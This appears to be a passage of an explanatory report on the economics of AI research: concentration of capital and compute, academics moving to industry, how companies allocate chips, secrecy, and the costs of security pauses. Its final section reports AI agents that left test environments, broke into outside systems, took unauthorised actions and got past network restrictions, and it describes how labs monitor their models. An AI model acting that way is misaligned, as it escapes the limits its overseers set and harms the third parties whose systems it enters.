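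## Concentration of AI capital in a few companies

Few companies can afford to train large models, so when a frontier company closes, its staff have few places to take their skills. Two American companies took about a third of the world's venture investment in the first nine months of 2026, and five companies use roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. This concentration changes the debate over whether ideas or money matter more, because if research depends on chips and a few managers allocate them, its pace depends partly on whose ideas those managers like.

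### Money, chips and models

Venture capital, the money investors put into young private companies in return for shares, reached $698.3 billion worldwide from January to September 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. This total comes from data by the research company CB Insights, reported in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies raised $495.5 billion of it, and nearly half of that went to OpenAI ($132 billion) and Anthropic ($95 billion). The number of AI deals fell by 21 per cent.

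Crunchbase, which also tracks investment, counts $679 billion over the same nine months. It found that 27 companies took about a third of the money in the third quarter, as National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) reports. Crunchbase and CB Insights differ more on AI's share of that quarter's funding, probably because they classify companies differently. Crunchbase puts it at almost two-thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), and CB Insights at about 55 per cent.

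Investment was less concentrated in 2025. Stanford HAI counted $344.7 billion of private investment in AI that year, and the largest round, OpenAI's $40 billion, made up about 12 per cent of it. The number of rounds above $1 billion rose from 15 to 28, but the number of newly funded AI companies also rose, by 71 per cent to 3,499. About 83 per cent of the money went to the United States, which received 23 times as much as China. These figures overstate the gap because they leave out Chinese state funds, which had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023.

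Venture figures also leave out Google and Meta, which pay for AI from their profits. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than all the world's venture investors put into start-ups in nine months. Much of that spending builds data centres for paying customers. It also lets the four companies decide who can rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rely on renting because they own very little of the hardware they use.

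Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five leading American developers used in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The last column of the table gives each company's notable models for 2025 from Stanford HAI, whose list covers models that set a record, drew many citations or were historically important.

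| Company | H100-equivalents, best estimate | 90% range | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 3 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 5 |

The five best estimates add up to 6.1 million, compared with a world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's report, though the two figures may be for slightly different dates. The ranges are wide because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier models, other products and customers.

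Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities working alone produced one, and the rest came from collaborations and other organisations. The five companies in the table account for 46 of the models, a smaller share than they have of the money. The number of chips a company has is only loosely related to the number of notable models it produces. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents and three notable models, while the South Korean company LG had four. These counts give a small specialised model the same weight as a frontier model, so they are a poor measure of who leads.

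### How universities fell behind

AlexNet, built at a university in 2012, needed only two gaming cards. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which used a set of 650 models, found that universities' share of the notable models that used the most compute for their time fell from about 65 per cent at the start of the 2010s to about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built 81 per cent of such models in 2022. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson had described the same change in *Science* in 2023, putting industry's share of the largest models at 11 per cent in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021.

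The main cause of this concentration was the growth of training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months from the early 2010s, against about every two years under Moore's Law. Over ten years, that is a millionfold increase, compared with 32-fold under Moore's Law. If chips had improved only at the pace of Moore's Law and their prices had stayed the same, the cost of a leading model would have risen about 33,000-fold. AI chips improved faster than that, so the real increase was smaller, but no university budget came close to matching it.

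Besides money, large training runs need engineers to deal with failing hardware, as Meta found with OPT, but doctoral students usually work alone or in small groups. The largest language-type model from a university-led team in the survey, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences using a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Its training took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the largest company model.

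Universities also moved away from subjects that needed many chips. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers. When such words became 10 per cent more common in a subject, the share of its papers written by university-only teams fell by 1.7 per cent on average, and by 2.8 per cent in language modelling. This is a correlation, and companies may have entered subjects that looked profitable and also needed more compute.

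Some academics turned to studying models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, the number of papers on Google's language model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. Free models let small research groups do work they could never have afforded. They also give companies influence over what universities study, because nobody outside a company can examine the inner workings of a model the company has not released.

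### Dividing chips inside a company

Having the most chips did not guarantee the lead. Google published the Transformer in 2017 and had far more computing power than OpenAI, yet OpenAI built GPT-3, which showed in 2020 what a very large Transformer could do. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and then helped lead Google Brain and Google's work on language models, attributes this to how each company allocated its chips.

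In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, Luan says that Google Brain ran a "Brain Credit Marketplace", which gave researchers credits to buy chip time at prices that varied with demand. To run a very large job, a researcher had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Google Brain's culture made this harder, because, as Luan describes it, researchers wrote papers with a few friends, so a colleague who gave up chips also gave up a paper.

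It is hard to assemble a large run this way. If 19 colleagues each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 19 would agree is about 14 per cent. A popular researcher in a large laboratory could improve the odds by asking more than 19 people. But each person asked would still weigh a certain loss against a small share of the credit for somebody else's result.

By contrast, OpenAI's managers chose a few large scientific goals and moved people and chips towards whatever was working, whether or not the method was new. Luan helped to write the paper on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and recalls that it described the model in about a paragraph because the design was standard. He thought established researchers would hate the paper. While his team was training GPT-3, he worried every day that Google would finish first. He now thinks Google would have won if it had given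 half of its chips to Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, who was already talking about models with a trillion weights.

Concentration works only if managers choose projects well. Suppose a laboratory can run either twenty small projects or one large one. Each small project has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth one unit, so the twenty together produce two units on average and have an 88 per cent chance of producing something. If the large project would be worth ten units, it does better on average when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent it produces three units on average, but it still fails seven times in ten. OpenAI reduced this risk by building successively larger models, each of which improved roughly as its researchers had predicted, so GPT-3 was much less risky than its size suggests.

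This is one person's account, and Luan has reasons to see it this way: he competed against Google, and when he gave the interview he was running Adept, a start-up that relied on focus to beat bigger rivals. The public record supports only part of his account. In October 2019 Google released T5, a model with 11 billion weights, seven times as many as GPT-2. In January 2021 Shazeer and two colleagues published the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion weights. It used only a small part of them for each word, so it needed much less compute than an ordinary model of that size. The market therefore did not stop Google from training large models, but Google's parent company published no ordinary model with more weights than GPT-3 until December 2021, about eighteen months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

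Caution about products may have mattered as much as the market for chips. Google had a very profitable search business to protect, while OpenAI had little to lose. Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. In 2023 Google merged its AI groups, which moved it towards the arrangement Luan thinks it had needed. It did so only after ChatGPT had threatened its business, so the timing fits either explanation.

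OpenAI's approach also helped it raise money. Luan demonstrated GPT-2 to Microsoft's executives at the last meeting before Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. He had prepared examples, but he also had to let the executives type whatever they liked into a version of the model that was only a day or two old. Twenty good papers would have been harder to demonstrate in a meeting. The investment paid for the compute that produced GPT-3, and each later model helped raise a larger sum. This cycle is a large part of how capital became so concentrated.

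Few outsiders know how companies divide their chips today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute in 2025 served users. A chip running an experiment cannot serve paying customers at the same time, so managers face a conflict that Google Brain's credit holders did not face in the same form.

### What universities lose

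Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI doctorates in North America going into industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Established academics leave too. A 2025 paper by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers about five years into their careers whose papers were among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite this result in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay for *Nature* reprinted on Schneier on Security. The ratio comes from a statistical model and does not show how many researchers leave. If the average veteran had a one in 1,000 chance of leaving in a given year, the highly cited younger researcher's chance would be one in ten.

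Companies attract researchers with high pay. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, enough to employ about 960 university researchers at $65,000 each. Such offers are very rare, and the difference between $65,000 and the $350,000 that a junior researcher can earn at OpenAI or Anthropic probably draws far more people to companies. Companies also attract researchers with better chips, since universities usually cannot provide the equipment for large experiments. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS papers, teams with company members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams', and about 30 per cent of them had better equipment than the best university teams.

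Universities can still offer researchers the freedom to publish. Schneier on Security cites evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20 per cent less if they let them publish. But a 20 per cent cut from $350,000 still leaves $280,000. Freedom to publish can therefore help one company recruit against another, but it will seldom close the gap between a company and a university.

There is less evidence on what happens to researchers' work after they move to companies. An earlier, 2021 version of Jurowetzki and colleagues' research tracked researchers' citations before and after they joined a company. Citations rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed. Better equipment and more colleagues could explain the rise. The shrinking gain could mean that they did less important research, or that they did just as much but their employers published less of it. Citation counts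 are not enough to tell which, and the difference matters a lot for the pace of AI.

The loss to students is easier to see. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Afterwards, students at those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The departures of tenured professors at leading universities did the most harm. Waldinger found a similar pattern in Germany after 1933, where students suffered more than the colleagues who stayed. But the AI professors chose to leave, and the best students may have followed them into companies, which would be a loss to universities but not to the field.

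Schneier and Sanders conclude that companies are wrong to bet on stars. They note that larger teams write papers with more impact, and that institutions such as the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, outlast any member. They want universities to raise the pay of students and junior researchers and to limit the growth of star salaries. Their evidence shows that teams matter, but not that it is foolish to pay a great deal for one member of a team. A star may be worth the money because of the people who come to work with that star, as at Göttingen. A better test would compare what a company gets from one enormous contract with what it gets from fifty ordinary ones, but no company has published the figures needed.

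Public money could replace some of the missing compute, but it is small beside company spending. According to Stanford HAI, the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, which is about 7 per cent of American private AI investment in 2025 alone. With a modest effort, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose data, code and weights are all public. The centre's main machine has a little over 10,000 advanced chips, well under 1 per cent of what OpenAI uses. The builders of Apertus are not trying to match frontier models and aim instead at uses in industry and public administration.

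Besiroglu and colleagues propose spending public compute on subjects that companies neglect, including how models work internally, safety, and uncertain research that could lead to new methods. Private donors have similar plans. Bratton reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, is trying to persuade academics to stay out of large companies and publish openly.

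### Did scaling crowd out other ideas?

Ilya Sutskever thinks AI companies have not explored widely, which may make universities more important. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He noted that important advances had needed little compute by the standards of their time. AlexNet is one example, and the models in the 2017 Transformer paper trained on a single machine with eight chips. Sutskever accepted that building the very best system takes more compute.

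Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. He regrets the order in which the work was done and what gets the attention of the best people. He does not claim that his company does less research than before.

Sutskever has a stake in his view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less compute than OpenAI, and its investors need to believe that ideas can make up for the difference. Hassabis runs one of the groups that the race has enriched, so his view is a mild admission against his own interest.

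The worry is also older than large language models. In 2016 a machine-learning researcher whom Work interviewed compared neural networks to a newly found hammer that people were using on everything, although most problems were not nails. Work interviewed only twelve people, who recommended one another. Still, universities built many more of the leading models then than they do now, so company money cannot have started the fashion for neural networks by itself.

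The harm done by a shared approach depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose five companies each bet on an idea with a 30 per cent chance of success. If they choose five unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one works is 83 per cent. If they all choose the same idea, the chance is 30 per cent, and four of them spend their money repeating the fifth's work. When the shared idea has a 90 per cent chance and the others only 30, each company is right to choose the shared one, but the field still learns less than it could. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pursues a different idea may fall behind on the product that funds its research.

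The counterargument is that a small share of a much larger compute budget can support more exploration than a large share of a small one. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. If half of the later total went to research, OpenAI could have given unfashionable ideas as many chips as the whole company had in 2023 by devoting less than an eighth of its research compute to them. Koch and Peterson's finding that the number of papers on methods other than neural networks held steady is consistent with this argument.

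Funding for AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic has also grown. CB Insights estimates that total AI funding rose 2.8-fold to $495.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which implies about $177 billion in the same months of 2025. Companies other than the two leaders raised about $268 billion in the 2026 period, more than the whole field had raised a year earlier, though in fewer deals.

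This argument applies better to small tests than to large ones. The compute for a leading training run has been growing four- to fivefold a year, or 16- to 25-fold in two years, and OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold. The company could therefore do about the same number of frontier-sized runs at the end of the period as at the start, or fewer. An idea whose advantage appears only at large scale, as was partly true of the Transformer, would be no more likely to get a full trial. Outsiders cannot check how many such trials take place.

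### Research companies without products

Researchers who want to pursue another idea can also leave and raise money for it, and several did so in 2025 and 2026 before they had anything to sell. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with other former OpenAI researchers. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion in a seed round (a company's first large sale of shares) at a $12 billion valuation, according to Stanford HAI. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to work on one distant goal without selling products before reaching it, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Yann LeCun's new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 to have AI run experiments in chemistry and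 physics.

These sums can fund a serious research programme for a while. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for a large training run, $2 billion would rent about 114,000 advanced chips for a year, slightly more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023. Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion would rent about 285,000, roughly a third of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025. This partly supports Sutskever's argument, because a company with no customers can use all its chips for research. But renting that many chips would use up the money in a year and leave nothing for salaries, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026.

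New companies do not always bring new ideas. Thinking Machines Lab's first product, released in October 2025, helps customers adapt existing language models, which is useful but stays within the main approach. LeCun's company and Periodic Labs have moved further from it. Investors seem willing to fund both kinds of company, and they judge them mostly by their people, since a company without a product gives them little else to judge. This money is therefore available mainly to researchers who are already famous, most of whom became famous at the companies they left.

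The large companies also hire from start-ups, sometimes bringing back people who had left them. Three of Thinking Machines Lab's founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Meta hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025. Larger companies sometimes hire a start-up's leading staff and pay to license its technology without buying the company. Google made such a deal with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025, agreeing to pay $2.4 billion for its technology, and had brought Shazeer back from Character.AI in a similar deal the year before.

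Such deals make it safer to start a research company. If the idea fails, the founders can expect good jobs and the investors may get some of their money back, which resembles the tolerance for failure that Manso recommends. The deals also bring researchers back to the few companies with the most chips, where others decide which projects get them. Luan, for example, explained on the podcast why focused start-ups could beat large companies. A few months later, Amazon hired him and much of his team from Adept, which had raised about $420 million.

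## Secrecy, information security and pauses in AI research

Most AI companies published their research freely until the early 2020s but now keep their best methods secret. Some of this unpublished knowledge still spreads when a large company hires a start-up's staff. The effect of secrecy on the pace of research depends on how much it slows other researchers, and on how much less companies would spend on research if rivals could read all their findings.

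### Costs and rewards

Secrecy wastes effort when researchers repeat searches that others have finished, including those that found nothing. It also shuts out people who might have improved a method or found a new use for it. Inside an organisation, it can stop colleagues from helping one another. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the young men who ran his group's calculating machines at Los Alamos did not know what the numbers were for. After the director got permission for Feynman to tell them, they went from solving three problems in nine months to solving nine in three months. This ninefold gain was not all due to openness, because the group had also invented quicker procedures, and Feynman was recalling events from some thirty years earlier.

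The case for secrecy is that it protects the reward for doing research. Suppose a training method costs $50 million to find, and is worth $80 million to a company that has it alone or $20 million to each of five companies if they all have it. If the finder must publish, it spends $50 million to gain $20 million, so no company looks for the method, although the five together would gain $100 million. If the finder can keep the method secret, one company has a reason to look, but the other four then go without it or pay for the same search again. Economists call the finder's ability to keep the gain appropriability.

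Economists have measured some of these effects in other fields where access to knowledge changed suddenly, but no study has measured them inside AI companies.

### Scientists cut off in 1914

The First World War split science into two camps. Foreign journals arrived very late or not at all, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) tracked university scientists in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to the share going to work from the scientists' own country.

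Scientists were more likely unaware of the enemy's wartime papers than unwilling to cite them, because they went on citing enemy papers from before the war as often as expected. Judging by their titles, papers from the two camps also became less similar in subject.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on the best research at home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had depended heavily on foreign work, fell by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists, who had not. The output of scientists who lost access to the most cited 1 per cent of papers fell at least twice as much as that of scientists who lost access to the top 3 or 5 per cent. The most productive scientists lost the most papers, though they had also been publishing the most.

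War disrupts science in many other ways, but the results held when the economists left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. They also found no sign in some 6,500 obituaries that the scientists who depended on foreign research had died in greater numbers.

The finding about top papers is the most relevant to AI, because frontier companies withhold the methods that other researchers most want to read about. But an AI researcher today is less isolated than a biochemist in 1916, who could not try out an unpublished German discovery. Anyone with a subscription can use a closed model, see what it can do and try to figure out how it works.

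### Secret patents in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, the United States imposed secrecy on inventors without any reward, a harsher arrangement than the one AI companies have chosen. The Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret or face up to two years in prison. It also stopped examining the application, so the inventor had no patent and usually nothing to sell. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the number of orders at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

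Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared both with ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among firms without government research contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were almost 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent. The gap came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was missing, although the inventions kept secret for longer were not forgotten.

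Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Firms that received many of them moved their patenting into other technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government contract reacted most. Gross doubts that firms kept inventing and only stopped applying for patents, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. The orders also delayed products. Almost no chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, while about a tenth of comparable terms did.

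Gross found no such loss of citations for inventions by government contractors. One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, so the knowledge kept moving within a trusted group. The policy also achieved its aim, since new technical terms from the secret patents seldom appeared in print before the end of the war.

These results show the harm secrecy does when inventors gain nothing from it. AI companies, by contrast, keep their methods secret to profit from them, and they sell the resulting models straight away. The finding that secrecy reduced follow-up work should therefore apply to AI better than the finding that it drove firms into other subjects.

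### Cheaper access to engineered mice

In another natural experiment, research tools became easier to use. Du Pont held patents on two ways of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted such mice needed a costly licence and had to report their progress to the company each year. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH signed agreements with Du Pont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Mice made in other ways did not become easier to get.

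*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008), an early version of the study, tracked citations to 2,223 papers that had introduced new mice. The agreements affected about a tenth of these papers, and citations to them rose by 24 per cent relative to the others. Citations from laboratory heads who had never cited the paper before rose by 28 per cent, and those from earlier users by 11 per cent. The newcomers also worked on new subjects, using keywords that nobody had previously linked to those mice.

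Easier access to engineered mice did not weaken scientists' incentive to invent. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) found that they created no fewer new engineered mice afterwards. This is weak evidence about AI companies, because academics who create mice mainly gain reputation from their papers, while a company has to recover its spending from customers. It is better evidence about what happens when a company gives away a model's weights, as Google did with BERT.

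### From open papers to closed models

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. But in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released in 2024, Ilya Sutskever wrote that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, which fits the evidence that researchers accept lower pay for the freedom to publish.

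OpenAI wrote in its charter of April 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. In 2020 it described GPT-3's size and training data in a paper but did not release the weights. The GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that month that the earlier openness had been a mistake.

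Other companies have also limited what they share. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. Google had published the Transformer, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was preparing to release its next generation of models closed, with open versions to come "eventually".

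Companies have also restricted what their own staff can learn. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Such rules make leaks less likely, but they also exclude colleagues who might have spotted a mistake. No company has published evidence of how often this happens.

An older economic model, which Murray and colleagues extend, suggests why research becomes more tightly controlled as it gets closer to a product. In the model, research proceeds in stages, and each must succeed before the next can begin. A company can tell its researchers to take the most practical path but must pay them extra for the loss of freedom. Academics cost less, but they choose their own path, which is only sometimes the practical one.

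Suppose the practical path works half the time, academics choose it half the time, and a finished product is worth 100. Academics cost 5 at each stage and company researchers cost 15.

| | Run by a company | Left to academics |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage, where success is worth 100 | 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 | 0.25 × 100 − 5 = 20 |
| Stage before it, where success is worth 35 | 0.5 × 35 − 15 = 2.5 | 0.25 × 35 − 5 = 3.75 |

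In the model, the company does better in the final stage of research and the academics do better in the earlier one. The model covers who directs research, not who can read it. Still, companies tightened control over AI research and stopped publishing it at about the time language models began to earn large revenues.

### How long secrets last

Rivals can learn a company's method when staff change jobs, researchers talk, or outsiders reconstruct it from what is public. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Rivals matched OpenAI's o1 about as quickly.

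Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, also lets rivals copy some of a closed model's abilities. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 using about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude. A student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3 per cent for R1. Much smaller students lose more of the original model's ability. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 per cent on a harder mathematics contest, against 79.8 per cent for R1.

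The gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of how long the leading companies keep their advantage. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had matched closed models' scores on several benchmarks 5 to 22 months after the closed models achieved them. In October 2025, using its Capabilities Index, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates measured the lag differently, so they do not show that it shrank. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the lag as roughly constant.

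A three-month lag between closed and open models would leave very little time for secrecy to work. Epoch AI notes that a rival who learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Open developers must therefore be finding many of the same methods before the closed companies release their models, or getting substantial help from closed models' outputs. Better chips or a larger budget could also shorten the lag without anyone learning a secret, though most open developers have less compute than the leaders.

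The measured lag starts when a company releases a model, but the company has the model earlier. OpenAI was already training its Astra models in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September. Its staff can use a new model for research before release, and Mink suggests in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that this could give the company a growing advantage. If a company used each model internally for three months before release, a three-month public lag would mean a six-month lag behind its own researchers. Companies can also lengthen the lag by keeping their strongest models from the public, since nobody can train on the outputs of a model they cannot use.

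The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish their weights. Baidu turned to open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed ones. If the strongest open developer kept its next model closed, the lag would jump even though no company had become better at keeping secrets.

### The cost of security in 2026

Until 2026, AI companies worried mostly about theft and leaks, but that year they also had to contain their own models. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into outside systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic also reported three incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models. Both companies then published unusually detailed accounts of the burden of responding.

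According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company first stopped all runs on its research machines that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked them one at a time before allowing them to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said this work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned run was still on hold when the paper came out, and the company restarted it on 28 August, more than five weeks after it discovered the July incident.

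Monitoring is the permanent expense. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the monitored models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for it.

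The 20 per cent overhead from monitoring applies only to the compute that models use to produce their attempts, not to OpenAI's whole research budget. If producing attempts takes 60 per cent of a training run's compute and adjusting the weights takes the rest, monitoring adds 12 per cent to the run. Even a 20 per cent overhead on all research would cause only a modest delay, because OpenAI's compute grows by 20 per cent in about seven weeks at its 2024 and 2025 rate.

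Pausing work on one AI model can free chips for others. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted it to its most secure research systems. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These percentages imply that Astra had held about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

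Still, the replacement research was probably worth less. Before the restriction, researchers had chosen to use those chips for Astra, so whatever they switched to was presumably their second choice. The figures also cover only one week and one kind of training. They show that restricting one model barely reduced computing, but not how much it slowed progress.

From early April, before it disclosed any of the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers who worked on the first phase of training took on security tasks, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the effort took priority over "other work (including research) where necessary", Gizmodo reports. The company also cut off most outgoing internet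 traffic from its systems, according to Fortune (2026).

The engineers' pay was a small part of the cost. At $350,000 a year each, 150 people cost about $22 million over five months, less than Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in a day. The larger part was the research and product work that they and their colleagues postponed, which Anthropic has not put a figure on.

After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OODA Loop reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but that some environments remained closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring. When OpenAI announced its own pause in mid-August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, but two weeks later it disclosed its pauses. This is a reason to be careful with companies' statements about their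 pace while events are still under way.

OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The pause had no fixed length, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

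### Whether weak security costs more time

A company that spends less time on security may lose more time later. Suppose that tightening a research system's security in advance takes two weeks and that a serious incident stops work for ten. The precaution saves time on average if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than 20 percentage points. The benefit is larger if an incident would also drive away customers or lead a government to impose its own delays. Preventing theft also protects the reward for further investment, because a rival who steals a model or its code gets the result of years of spending.

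OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Before July it did not monitor every run in which models used tools, and it then had to rebuild its research systems while much of its work was stopped. Doing the same work earlier, one system at a time, would probably have been less disruptive. But the September pause came about a month after OpenAI announced its stricter controls, so starting earlier might not have prevented the next interruption. Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on poor operational security, which better security would address, and partly on how its models behaved, which it would not, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

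Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that slowing down should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view but casts doubt on whether market pressure will allow it. A company that stops for six weeks bears the full burden of the delay, while its rivals gain six weeks and share in the benefit if its caution prevents a disaster. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's August figures suggest that such an agreement would have to cover more than the newest model, because researchers found other uses for most of the chips within a week.
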